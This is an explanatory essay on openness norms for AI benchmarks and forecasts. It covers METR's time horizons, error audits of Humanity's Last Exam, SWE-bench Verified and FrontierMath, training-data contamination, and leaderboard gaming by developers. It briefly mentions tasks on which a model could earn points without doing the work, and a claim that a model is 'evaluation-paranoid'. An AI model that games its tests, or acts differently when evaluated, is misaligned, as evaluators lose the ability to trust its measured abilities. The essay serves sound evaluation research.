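# Openness norms for publishing AI capability evaluations and forecasting models

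## What is there to publish about an evaluation or a forecasting model?

A capability evaluation measures what an AI system can do, using tasks, questions or trials with human participants. AI companies evaluate their own models, and universities, government institutes and nonprofits also run evaluations. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that many leading developers have committed to basing their safety precautions on such measurements. Some people who try to work out how fast AI will advance build a forecasting model, an explicit set of equations, data and judgements that produces a prediction. Evaluators and forecasters both have to decide how much of their working to publish.

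A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. In one item from the benchmark that Kwa and colleagues used, the task is to pick which of four files probably holds a password, and the right answer is the one called credentials.txt. A harder item, which takes a skilled person about eight hours, is to write a much faster version of a program that tests trading strategies. An evaluation can also be an experiment. For example, an evaluator might ask one group of volunteers to plan a laboratory procedure with a model's help and another group to plan it without, and then compare the plans.

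The same model can do well or badly on the same items depending on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and tuning an evaluator uses to bring out its best performance. The nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) saw this when it moved its tests to a new software framework. METR (2026) reported in January that it gave five models the same tasks in both frameworks, and two of them, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better in the old one.

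A transcript is the full record of what a model did during a test run, including the commands it typed, the errors it got back, and the point at which it stopped. Transcripts hold information that a score leaves out. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a later OpenAI model. In 12 of its runs, GPT-4 kept repeating an action that had already failed, while o1 did this in 2. The most common fault in o1's runs was giving up too early, which happened in 16 of them.

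### The parts of an evaluation

An evaluation's score is the part that makes headlines, but an evaluator can also publish the test's purpose, the method, a few sample items, the complete set of items, the answer keys, the grading code, the elicitation methods, the transcripts, the human baselines (records of how people did on the same items) and the funding sources. The evaluator can release any of these and withhold the rest.

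Grading code, the software that decides whether an attempt succeeded, matters more than it seems to because it can be wrong. When METR revised its task collection in January 2026, it removed 15 tasks and changed 53, generally because the description was confusing, the scoring had errors, or a model could earn points without doing the work.

Human baselines depend heavily on who the humans were. Kwa and colleagues timed repairs to METR's own software and found that hired contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. Readers learn much more from the claim that a model can do "an 81-minute task" if they also know who took 81 minutes to do it.

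Funding belongs on the list because an evaluator may have a commercial interest in the results. Scale AI sells training data to AI developers and also runs SEAL, a leaderboard with secret test items. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) argues that this double role can favour Scale's clients, since the data they buy may resemble the test.

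Truong and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, sort the parts of a benchmark into two groups. Test content is the questions, the answer keys, the rule for deciding whether an answer matches the key, and the procedure for combining marks into one number. Test design is what the test is meant to measure, how its makers built it, and the evidence that it does measure that. Makers can publish one and withhold the other. For the SAT, the American college entrance exam, the College Board keeps live questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. HELM, a Stanford collection of tests for language models, has a thoroughly documented design and also publishes nearly all of its content. Truong and colleagues favour private content with public design.

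Scoring doesn't fit neatly into this division. Truong and colleagues define it as content because developers can tune their models to a published formula, such as the one Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous answers, uses to convert votes into rankings. But when they argue for publishing the design, they include scoring criteria and scoring methods among the things to disclose. Elicitation and transcripts don't clearly belong to either group, because they are part of a particular run of the test rather than the test itself. The division is still useful, though it doesn't settle every case.

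### An example: METR's time horizon

METR's best-known measurement, the time horizon, is an example. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where METR publishes the results, defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a person takes, at which an AI agent is expected to succeed with a given probability. An agent here is a model together with the software that lets it use tools.

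For most of the tasks METR pays skilled professionals to do the work and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of the task. (The geometric mean gives less pull to one very slow person than the ordinary average does.) Each agent then attempts every task several times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a failure. Agents pass most of the short tasks and fewer of the long ones, so METR fits an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to the record. It can be written as

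$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where *p* is the probability that the agent succeeds on a task that takes a person time *t*. The other two numbers, *h* and *β*, differ from agent to agent, and a computer looks for the pair that makes the actual pattern of passes and failures most probable. When *t* equals *h*, the fraction *t/h* is 1 and *p* comes out at one half, whatever *β* is. So *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope *β* governs how quickly success falls away on longer tasks. Suppose an agent has an *h* of two hours and a *β* of 1. The formula gives it an 80% chance on a half-hour task, 50% on a two-hour task and 20% on an eight-hour task. METR publishes the 80% horizon as well, which in the 2025 paper was four to six times shorter than the 50% one.

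A time horizon is easy to misread. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, a page that reproduces the figures, describes a model's result as based on the longest task it can complete, which is looser than METR's definition. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks that take 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon also doesn't measure how long an agent can work unattended or identify which jobs a manager could hand over. METR (2026) cautions that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more.

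METR publishes much of what is behind the number, including the paper, the analysis code and the raw data, so anyone can refit the curve, and outsiders have. It keeps most of the tasks private, and said in a March 2026 note that about 15% were public. The collection then had 228 tasks from three sources. SWAA has questions that take seconds, HCAST has software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks that take from minutes to many hours, and RE-Bench has day-long research engineering problems. Statements and solutions were public for 1 of the 66 SWAA tasks, 28 of the 157 HCAST tasks and all 5 RE-Bench tasks, each with a request not to train on them.

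| Part | What METR makes public |
|---|---|
| Score | 50% and 80% horizons for the publicly available models it has measured |
| Purpose and method | The 2025 paper, with later notes on limits and corrections |
| Items and answers | 34 of 228 tasks, as of March 2026 |
| Scoring | The code that turns passes and failures into a horizon; the marking code for most tasks stays private with the tasks |
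| Elicitation | A general account: METR picks the tools and settings on a small separate set of tasks, then runs the main test |
| Transcripts | Counts and examples of failures in the 2025 paper |
| Human baselines | Time estimates for individual tasks, and a profile of the contractors |

Even the private tasks are not completely secret. *How to game the METR plot* notes that an appendix to the HCAST paper describes what each task is about. The public tasks are enough to be useful to other researchers. *Think Fast* (2026), an outside study of what models can do without first reasoning in writing, drew on the 11 of HCAST's 78 task families that METR has released.

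Kwa and colleagues explain in a footnote that they held back the rest to make it less likely that developers train AI systems on the tasks, by accident or on purpose. The presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data is usually called contamination, and the items that an evaluator keeps from developers and the public form a held-out set. Holding items out takes some effort, because an evaluator has to send each one to the model to test it, and the company running the model could store what it receives. For its private tasks, METR therefore requires open-source models to run with providers that retain no data.

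Publishing the smaller details can change how much trust a score deserves. METR disclosed in January 2026 that it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more, and that the other 26 lengths were estimates. These long tasks matter most for the strongest models, and nobody could have inferred the weakness from the curve.

These figures describe the collection in early 2026. On 20 November, METR published an update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). The update adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), so the 15% figure may no longer hold.

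### The parts of a forecasting model

A forecasting model also has several parts. Its output, usually a date or a probability, depends on the equations, the code that runs them, the data, the parameter values and the judgements that someone added by hand.

Kwa and colleagues built a small forecasting model from their own measurements. Its equation is a straight line relating the logarithm of the time horizon to an AI model's release date. Its data are the horizons of leading AI models released from 2019 to early 2025. Its main parameter is the slope of the line, expressed as a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. Its output is the date when the horizon reaches one month of human work, or 167 hours. Starting from o3's horizon of 110 minutes, that takes about six and a half doublings, or a little under four years. Their central estimate was mid-2029, slightly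 later than this calculation suggests because o3 was above the trend line.

The forecast depends heavily on two judgements. The researchers chose a threshold of one month, partly because new employees become productive at about that point. They also chose which years to fit. When they used only the models of 2024 and 2025, half the probability fell between late 2026 and the end of 2027. They had little confidence in that version, which used only seven models, but a reader who saw only "mid-2029" would not know that the date depended on the choice of years.

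The data can change too. After METR added tasks to its collection in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR attributed the change to lower estimates for older models and higher ones for recent models, and thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different distribution of difficulty. So even if a forecaster publishes every equation and line of code, outsiders can't check an important input if it is a score from a test whose items are private.

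### Who gets to see what

"Open" and "closed" are therefore poor descriptions of a whole evaluation or forecasting model. Whoever publishes one has to decide how much of each part to share with each audience, since a document can go to an auditor or a government institute without being published online. Giving different levels of detail to the public, to trusted bodies and to the developer is called tiered disclosure.

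Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes METR's recent study of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. METR worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, interviewed staff, and saw data on training, computing power and unreleased models. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at nearly twice its earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

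The public got that conclusion but little of the evidence for it. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR reported that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. Anthropic said it did so because the material could speed up other AI developers. The company had already published its own figure, 1.7 times, in a model report (the document a developer publishes with a new model, also called a system card or model card). METR explained that its own figure was higher because it included data from models not yet released. Outsiders can read both figures and the explanation, but they have to take METR's word for most of the rest.

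Decisions about disclosure depend on checking, gaming and misuse. Checking is a reason to publish, because outsiders can find mistakes only in what they can examine. Gaming means raising a score without a matching improvement in the ability it is meant to measure, and it is easier for a developer who has the items and the scoring rule. Misuse is a concern when the details of a test would help someone do harm, as detailed questions and answers about making a pathogen might. This is an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information.

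## What errors come to light when methods are published?

The main argument for openness is that outsiders find mistakes the authors missed. Four AI tests offer some evidence on whether they do. People eventually found serious errors in all four, although the tests differed in how much was public. METR published its data but kept most of its tasks private. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, were published online with their answers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, kept secret almost all the problems in its mathematics benchmark FrontierMath.

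### METR's time horizons

In May 2025 abstractapplic, a pseudonymous writer who had contributed one of METR's tasks, reanalysed the published data in *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* (2025). The writer first reproduced METR's main result, that AI agents would manage month-long tasks before 2030, and then removed parts of the data to see whether the result held up.

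One suspicion concerned the tasks whose lengths METR had estimated rather than timed. Nobody had completed abstractapplic's task under timed conditions, so METR relied mainly on the hours reported by a tester whom abstractapplic had recruited. Both were paid more if the reported hours were higher. METR's data also listed the easy version of the task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10. But when abstractapplic dropped every estimated task, the forecast barely changed, probably because agents failed most of those tasks and their exact lengths therefore had little effect on the fitted curve. The post warned that this might change with the next year's agents.

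A second check looked much worse for METR. Using only the 32 tasks labelled as fully private, which only METR had seen and used, abstractapplic got a date of mid-2039. A delay of about ten years would have suggested that much of the apparent progress came from models being trained on the tasks or similar ones.

Two METR researchers replied in the comments. Thomas Kwa pointed out that cutting 170 tasks to 32 widens the error bars by a factor of about √(170/32), or 2.3. The cut had also removed all the very easy tasks, and without those the models before GPT-4 had no successes to measure. That left two years of data instead of six, which tripled the remaining error and made it about seven times as large as in the original estimate. Megan Kinniment noticed that the filter had removed SWAA, the questions that take seconds, although METR had kept those private too. When abstractapplic put them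 back, the date moved to mid-2030, only half a year later than with all the tasks. With only the models since GPT-4o, the delay was two years. abstractapplic corrected the post and admitted that it would have made sense to show METR the numbers first.

The outsider made the biggest error in this exchange. The exchange still showed the value of publishing data, because METR's staff could work out where the odd result came from and any reader could follow the argument. However, abstractapplic knew about the most worrying detail, the pay incentive, from having been a contractor.

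METR's own mistake took longer to surface. To fit the horizon *h* and slope *β*, its software was supposed to maximise a quantity called the log-likelihood, *L*. Until 3 March 2026 it maximised this instead:

$$10L - \beta^2$$

The second term penalises steep curves. Statisticians often add such a penalty to stop a model from fitting noise, but METR concluded that there was no good reason to push slopes towards zero. The penalty made every curve a little too flat. A strong agent passes most of METR's tasks, so its curve crosses 50% near the hardest ones, where there is little data to constrain it. Flattening the curve moves that crossing towards even harder tasks. Removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less.

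METR didn't say in its note who had spotted the mistake, so it is hard to tell whether the correction is evidence for or against outside checking. The mistake had apparently been there since the 2025 paper, and abstractapplic had reproduced the headline results without mentioning it, which isn't surprising because anyone who repeats a calculation faithfully will also repeat its mistakes.

In the same note, METR tried other curves, including one that an outsider, Gus Hamilton, had already fitted to its data. His version uses survival analysis, treating an agent's failure at a task as a death. For Claude Opus 4.6, then the strongest model by this measure, reasonable choices of method gave 50% horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5.

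METR also returned to the problem of uncertain task lengths. It judged that 80% of its estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. To measure the effect of these errors, its researcher added artificial noise to the lengths, recorded how far the horizons moved, and extrapolated back to a dataset with no noise. The problem had grown with newer models, as abstractapplic had expected. The correction made little difference to the 50% horizon for models before Claude Opus 4.5, but it cut the horizon for Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. METR warned against relying on the exact figure.

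When METR repeated the private-task comparison, leaving out the public tasks changed most models' 50% horizons by 5 to 10% but reduced Opus 4.6's by 40%. A handful of research engineering problems accounted for nearly all of that drop. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR suspected that the model was simply good at that kind of problem.

All of this work reused published numbers. Outsiders could not see most of the faults in the tasks themselves, such as those METR dealt with in its January 2026 revision.

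### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI collected 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 specialists and published them with their answers, holding back a further private set. The two organizations offered $500,000 in prizes and accepted only questions that leading models got wrong. A question with a wrong official answer can pass this filter, because a model that answers it correctly is marked wrong.

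Human reviewers came next, but Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that reviewers weren't expected to verify a solution in full if doing so would take more than five minutes.

FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, tested its agents on the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam in 2025 and noticed answers that looked wrong. It brought in experts and concluded that peer-reviewed research directly contradicted the answers to 29% of the text-only questions, give or take 3.7 points. A forum post, *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* (2025), quotes some of its examples. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a percentage of all terrestrial matter, and the official answer was oganesson. Scientists have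 made only five atoms of oganesson and expect it to be a solid. Another official answer was that adult snakeflies feed on nectar, but FutureHouse could find no good source for this.

Humanity's Last Exam reports an expert disagreement rate of about 18% for its biology, chemistry and health questions. Phan and colleagues ran this review themselves, using several reviewers and letting each question's writer respond. The rate rose to 25% when they counted every question that at least one reviewer objected to, a method they thought was close to FutureHouse's. They estimated a rate of 15.4% for the whole public set from a sample of 200 questions, which implies a margin of error of about five points either way.

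Part of the gap between 29% and 18% therefore comes from what each side counted. The authors had a reasonable case for using several reviewers, since sometimes one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that the others had missed. They also argued that contributors had based some questions on their own laboratory experience, which a literature search wouldn't confirm. That defence is weaker than it seems, because if only the person who wrote a question can confirm the answer, nobody else can check whether the question is hard or the answer is wrong.

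A third group, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), has since gone through the whole exam in *HLE-Verified*. They left 668 questions as they were, revised 1,143 and classed 689 as uncertain. A revision could change the question, the answer or only the explanation, and the uncertain questions include some that the team lacked the expertise to settle, so these counts don't mean that nearly three quarters of the answers were wrong. Eight leading models gained 7 to 10 percentage points on average on the revised exam, and 30 to 40 points on the items where the original question or answer was wrong. For comparison, GPT-5 had scored 25.3% on the original.

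Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, and they used AI models to help find and check errors. Human experts made the final decisions, but using models this way could still bias the new answer key towards the answers models tend to give. The team released its revised questions with a record of the changes, so others can check for this bias.

The exam's preprint appeared in January 2025, and by 20 September both FutureHouse's audit and the authors' reply were public. The authors also set up a bounty for error reports and promised a version they would keep updating. This is about as well as publication can be expected to work. FutureHouse and the authors still disagree about the error rate, but readers can look up the oganesson question and judge for themselves.

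### SWE-bench Verified

Each problem in SWE-bench starts from a real bug report in an open-source Python project. The AI model writes a fix without seeing the automatic tests that check whether it works. Some tests in the original collection, published in 2023, rejected correct fixes. OpenAI, which had not built the collection, had three software engineers check each of 1,699 problems. In August 2024 it published 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified.

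By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wondered whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the test. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least 59.4% of the 138 problems OpenAI audited had serious flaws. These were the problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently over 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported.

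In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a detail that a correct fix didn't need. One set of tests required a function called get_annotation, a name that wasn't in the bug report, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the model hadn't been asked to do. For example, one problem described a single bug, but its tests came from a code change that fixed three. Another 5.1% had other faults.

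The 59.4% figure applies to a sample of problems that OpenAI chose because a model kept failing them, not to SWE-bench Verified as a whole. Broken tests are one cause of repeated failure, so the sample was bound to contain a higher share of them than the full benchmark.

The audit found flaws in 59.4% of 138 problems, which is 82 problems, or about 16% of the full 500. That is a lower limit, because some of the 362 problems outside the audit may also be flawed. Their tests are unlikely to reject every good fix, since o3 regularly passed them, but they could accept bad fixes, which an audit of failures won't catch.

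The two rounds of checking give mixed evidence on openness. In 2024 OpenAI could examine and repair someone else's test because the test was public. But the flaws that survived stayed in a public, widely used benchmark for another 18 months, and OpenAI, the maker of the Verified set, reported them in this audit. (It also reported that models had seen some of the solutions in training, which is a separate problem.) According to OpenAI, catching the faults took several large rounds of human review. Few outsiders have a reason to pay for that, but OpenAI did because its own models were losing marks to bad tests.

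### FrontierMath

A typical FrontierMath problem takes a research mathematician several hours, and the hardest take days. Mathematicians reviewed every problem before Epoch AI accepted it. Epoch AI then commissioned second reviews of a random sample and reported that about 1 in 20 problems had errors that needed correcting.

On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Human reviewers followed up, and Epoch released a new version on 12 June. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), the update addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 and removed 12.

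Epoch finished the main collection of 300 problems on 28 February 2025 and the 50 hardest on 30 June, according to systems-analysis.ru, a wiki. Faulty problems therefore stayed in the main collection for more than 15 months, and in the hardest group for more than 11.

It isn't clear why the early sample was so far off. The two reviews may have counted different things as errors. Reviewers who have the official solution may also tend to follow it and miss a subtle mistake, whereas a model that solves the problem from scratch and gets a different answer gives someone a reason to check again.

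According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which summarises Epoch's posts, the corrections raised scores across the board but left the ranking of models broadly similar. If that is right, the old scores were still a fair guide to the models' relative ability in mathematics, but a poor measure of how much each could do.

OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath and could see many of its problems and solutions. TechCrunch's *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025) recounts that Epoch did not disclose this access until 20 December 2024, the day OpenAI announced o3. Carina Hong, a doctoral student in mathematics at Stanford, said that six mathematicians who had contributed significantly to the benchmark told her they hadn't known OpenAI would have exclusive access, and that most of them weren't sure they would have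 taken part if they had known.

Epoch AI conceded that it had not communicated clearly enough about its arrangement with OpenAI. Its *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns them, and can see the problems and solutions except for a held-out set. Epoch may test any model and publish the results. In the January 2025 forum thread *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, one reader was surprised that Epoch's contract had stopped it from revealing the arrangement sooner. OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems, and another commenter thought a written promise would at least be legally riskier to break.

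Epoch could have disclosed who funded the test and who could read the answers without revealing any of the problems. Hiding this did more damage to Epoch's reputation for independence than keeping the problems secret. The secrecy also meant that the only outside organisation known to have most of the answers was a company whose models the test was scoring.

### How far the cases can be compared

FrontierMath's 42% and the figures for the public tests measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that secrecy causes errors.

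| Test | Share with problems | Share of what | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (FutureHouse) | 29% | Text-only chemistry and biology questions | Published research contradicts the answer |
| Humanity's Last Exam (its authors) | About 18% | Biology, chemistry and health questions | Expert reviewers disagree with the answer |
| SWE-bench Verified | At least 59.4% | 138 problems that o3 often failed | Flawed tests or problem description |
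| FrontierMath | 42% | All 350 problems | Epoch corrected or removed the problem |

The subjects differ too. Very few people can check a research-level mathematics problem, and they might have missed the same errors even if Epoch had published every problem. An engineer can at least run code and see what happens.

The public tests also weren't clearly corrected faster than the private ones. SWE-bench Verified's flaws lasted about as long as FrontierMath's. The big audits of both came in the first half of 2026, as did the full revision of Humanity's Last Exam, and the timing may have more to do with AI progress than with openness. Once models can answer most questions correctly, people start to suspect errors in the ones that models still get "wrong", whether the test is public or private.

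The cases do support the narrower claim that publishing a test or model lets more people check it. FutureHouse found errors in Humanity's Last Exam because it could read the answers, just as outsiders found errors in the published model behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress. Outsiders may find the errors in a public test, though it may take a long time, but only the owner and people the owner lets in can check a private one. Epoch did check, and to its credit it published an embarrassing result. If it had not, outsiders with a dozen sample problems could not have found that 147 were faulty. Other private tests may have equally high error rates that will go unnoticed until their owners check.

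## How does publishing a test affect its scores?

Publishing a test lets outsiders check it, but can also raise scores without any gain in the ability the test is meant to measure. The test items may have been in a model's training data, or its developer may have trained it on very similar problems. A model with internet access may look up the answers during the test. Developers can also submit many versions of a model and report only the best score, which can raise the reported score even when the items are secret.

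### Test items in the training data

Contamination is often accidental. Developers train language models on text from the web, and test items get into that text when someone posts the test, quotes a question in a paper or argues about an answer on a forum. Some items are online before they become part of a test. For example, the bug reports and fixes in SWE-bench came from public software projects that many developers train on.

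Test makers often ask developers to leave their items out of training data by putting a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, in a benchmark's files. Developers can then search for the string and discard anything that contains it. *Reasons to care about canary strings* traces the practice to BIG-bench, a 2022 collection of language tasks. Many later benchmarks included BIG-bench's string within their own, so a developer who filtered only for the old string would also exclude the newer tests.

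*Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) points out that the string works only if developers know about it and act on it, and that it can't stop a developer who wants to cheat. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could all recite the BIG-bench string, and so can Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Reciting it doesn't prove that a model was trained on test items, because the string also appears in blog posts that contain none. The forum post *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* therefore goes too far in concluding that Google had probably trained on a broad set of benchmark data.

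According to a commenter on *Reasons to care about canary strings* who claimed direct knowledge of Gemini, Google chose not to filter by canary string. It searches instead for the text of benchmark questions, which also catches copies posted without the string. The commenter would have preferred to do both.

Researchers can estimate how far contamination has raised scores by writing a new test that closely matches the old one and comparing the results. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) did this for GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems that OpenAI published in 2021. The researchers' employer, Scale AI, paid people to write new problems without help from AI. After three rounds of review and some trimming to match the size of GSM8k's answers, the new set, GSM1k, had 1,205 problems.

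The comparison is only fair if the two tests are equally hard, so the researchers checked whether they were. People asked to pick out the one new problem from a set with four old ones were right 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, volunteers solved about 4.1 of the old problems and 4.4 of the new ones. Two language models from before GSM8k's publication did about equally well on both tests.

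Some later models were less accurate on the new problems than on GSM8k's published ones, by up to 8%. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems. Models with larger drops tended to be more likely to generate GSM8k's own text, although the relationship was only moderate. The strongest models, including the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, showed little or no drop.

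Zhang and colleagues considered two explanations for this. The leading developers might have filtered their data more carefully, or their models might have become good enough at arithmetic to solve new problems whether or not they had seen the old ones. They leaned towards the second, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have filtered the data for just one model. Even the models with large drops could do some real arithmetic. Phi-2, for example, lost 6% but still solved more than half of the new problems.

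A gap between two tests is indirect evidence, since nobody outside the companies could see what the models had trained on. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) deliberately exposed models to test answers. The experiment used 2,048 small programming tasks with four options each. Nothing in a task indicated which option was right, so a model that hadn't seen the answer could only guess. Singh trained one copy of each model on the answers to half the tasks and another copy on the answers to the other half, repeating each training record 32 times.

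Seeing the answers raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, from about 25%. Rewording the tasks barely changed the gain, and changing the names and structure of the data still left a gain of 2.8 to 5.6 points. A test maker therefore can't assume that rewording an old test removes contamination. The size of these gains is harder to apply to real tests, because memory was the only way to beat chance on these tasks, while a model gains nothing from having seen an item it could have solved anyway.

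*Gaperon* (2025) describes a set of French and English language models, including one that the researchers deliberately trained on benchmark test data. The test data raised scores less than they expected, and the benefit tailed off as they added more. They thought the rest of the training text had kept the model from simply memorising the tests. Still, the contaminated model could match the scores of leading models, which would be enough to mislead someone choosing between them.

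The clearest recent case is SWE-bench Verified, which also had flawed tests. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that its reviewers considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a new setting named edit_only, which the bug report didn't explicitly mention. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled roughly which release of the software had introduced that setting.

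OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every problem in the set, trying different prompts over as many as 15 turns. GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview all reproduced the original fix, or exact details of the problem's wording, for at least some problems. Gemini gave a problem's description and complete fix from its ID number alone. Claude quoted a programmer's comment from the code word for word.

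OpenAI concluded that gains on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. That may be right, but OpenAI didn't publish a count of the affected problems or an estimate of how many points they added. It recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, where its method found fewer and milder cases of exposure, although it later estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken. Keeping SWE-bench Verified secret would have had a limited effect, because the bug reports and fixes would still have been on the web.

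### Training towards a known test

A developer can prepare for a test without seeing the actual items. Knowing the topics may be enough, just as a student who knows an exam will be mostly about the French Revolution can skip the rest of the book. Developers care about their results. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing power to get a high score on the ARC-AGI benchmark.

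METR's time horizon has drawn this criticism. The best models' horizons rose from about one hour to more than four in 2025, but the forum post that pointed out HCAST's public task descriptions counted only 14 tasks in METR's collection that took people between one and four hours. Most tasks of about that length were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning engineering. A developer could generate practice problems on those topics, or buy them from a contractor, and raise its models' horizons without seeing METR's private tasks. The writer didn't accuse anyone of doing so. OpenAI had said publicly that it was working on those skills for its Codex coding models, and it had plenty of commercial reasons to.

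By a rough calculation, solving just one or two more tasks would noticeably change an agent's result. Going from one hour to four takes two doublings. If the 14 tasks were spread evenly over that range, there would be seven per doubling, so an agent that solved one more task would gain about a seventh of a doubling, or 10%. An agent that solved two more would gain 22%. At METR's 2025 estimate of one doubling every 207 days, a developer could keep up with the trend by solving about one extra task a month.

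METR already reported very wide uncertainty in its time horizon estimates. For Claude Opus 4.5, it estimated 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

A METR researcher replied in a personal capacity, mainly to the post's separate claim that METR's S-shaped curve almost guaranteed an exponential trend. The researcher fitted a much cruder curve, still got an exponential trend, and suggested that the choice of curve wasn't responsible. Another commenter noted that the trend also rested on six years of earlier results and on similar findings in other datasets. These are good replies about the overall trend, but they don't rule out that practice on the right topics had inflated a particular model's horizon.

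METR's later comparison of public and private tasks doesn't rule it out either. Leaving out the public tasks can show whether a model has trained on them, but not whether it has practised on the topics of the private tasks. Adding tasks helps more, because each task then has less effect on the score. METR has added tasks twice since the post appeared.

Experimental evidence suggests that this kind of preparation works. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025; not the Singh who wrote *LeakScale*) studied the voting website Chatbot Arena. They trained a small model several times on the same amount of data, varying how much of it came from Arena conversations. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena-style questions, rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% when Arena conversations made up 70% of the data. It improved little on other tasks.

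LMArena, which runs the site, objected to the researchers' conclusion in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would gain as much with Arena's human voters. That is correct, but ArenaHard is itself a test, and the model doubled its score there after training that did little to improve its scores on other tests.

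Whether this counts as gaming depends on what people take the score to mean. A model that has practised on cybersecurity contests is better at them, but it is a mistake to read its higher horizon as progress in software work generally.

### Reporting the best of many attempts

Developers can test unreleased models on Chatbot Arena under code names. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta before it released Llama 4 in 2025, and 10 from Google between January and March of that year. A developer could test several versions and release whichever did best, and the other scores stayed private.

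Luck alone can make this profitable. Suppose a developer has 27 versions of a model, all equally good, and each has a 50% chance of getting any item right on a 100-item test. The standard error, which is the typical distance between a version's score and its true ability, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{100}} = 0.05$$

or 5 percentage points. The highest of 27 independent results will, on average, be about two standard errors above the middle, so the best version will score about 60%. On a fresh set of items, it would go back to about 50%. Real versions of one model tend to fail on the same items, which makes the spread smaller. A longer test also helps. With 10,000 items the standard error is half a point, and the lucky winner scores about 51%.

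Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model to the real Arena site, which rates models much as chess federations rate players. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the gap was ordinary statistical noise. That is correct, but a developer who publishes only the higher score still benefits from the noise.

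They disagree much more about how large the effect usually is. *The Leaderboard Illusion* relies on a simulation and reports its result inconsistently. A summary of the findings gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, while the main text gives about 50 points from 20. LMArena objected that the gain depends on how much the simulated versions vary, and that the researchers had chosen the amount of variation arbitrarily. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

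The margins of error allow a rough check. A margin of 20 points means a standard error of about 10, so the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high. More votes would shrink the error and bring this figure closer to LMArena's. On the usual chess scale, an 11-point lead means winning about 51.6% of votes against an otherwise equal rival. That advantage is tiny, but a 17-point gap was enough to put four models between two identical ones.

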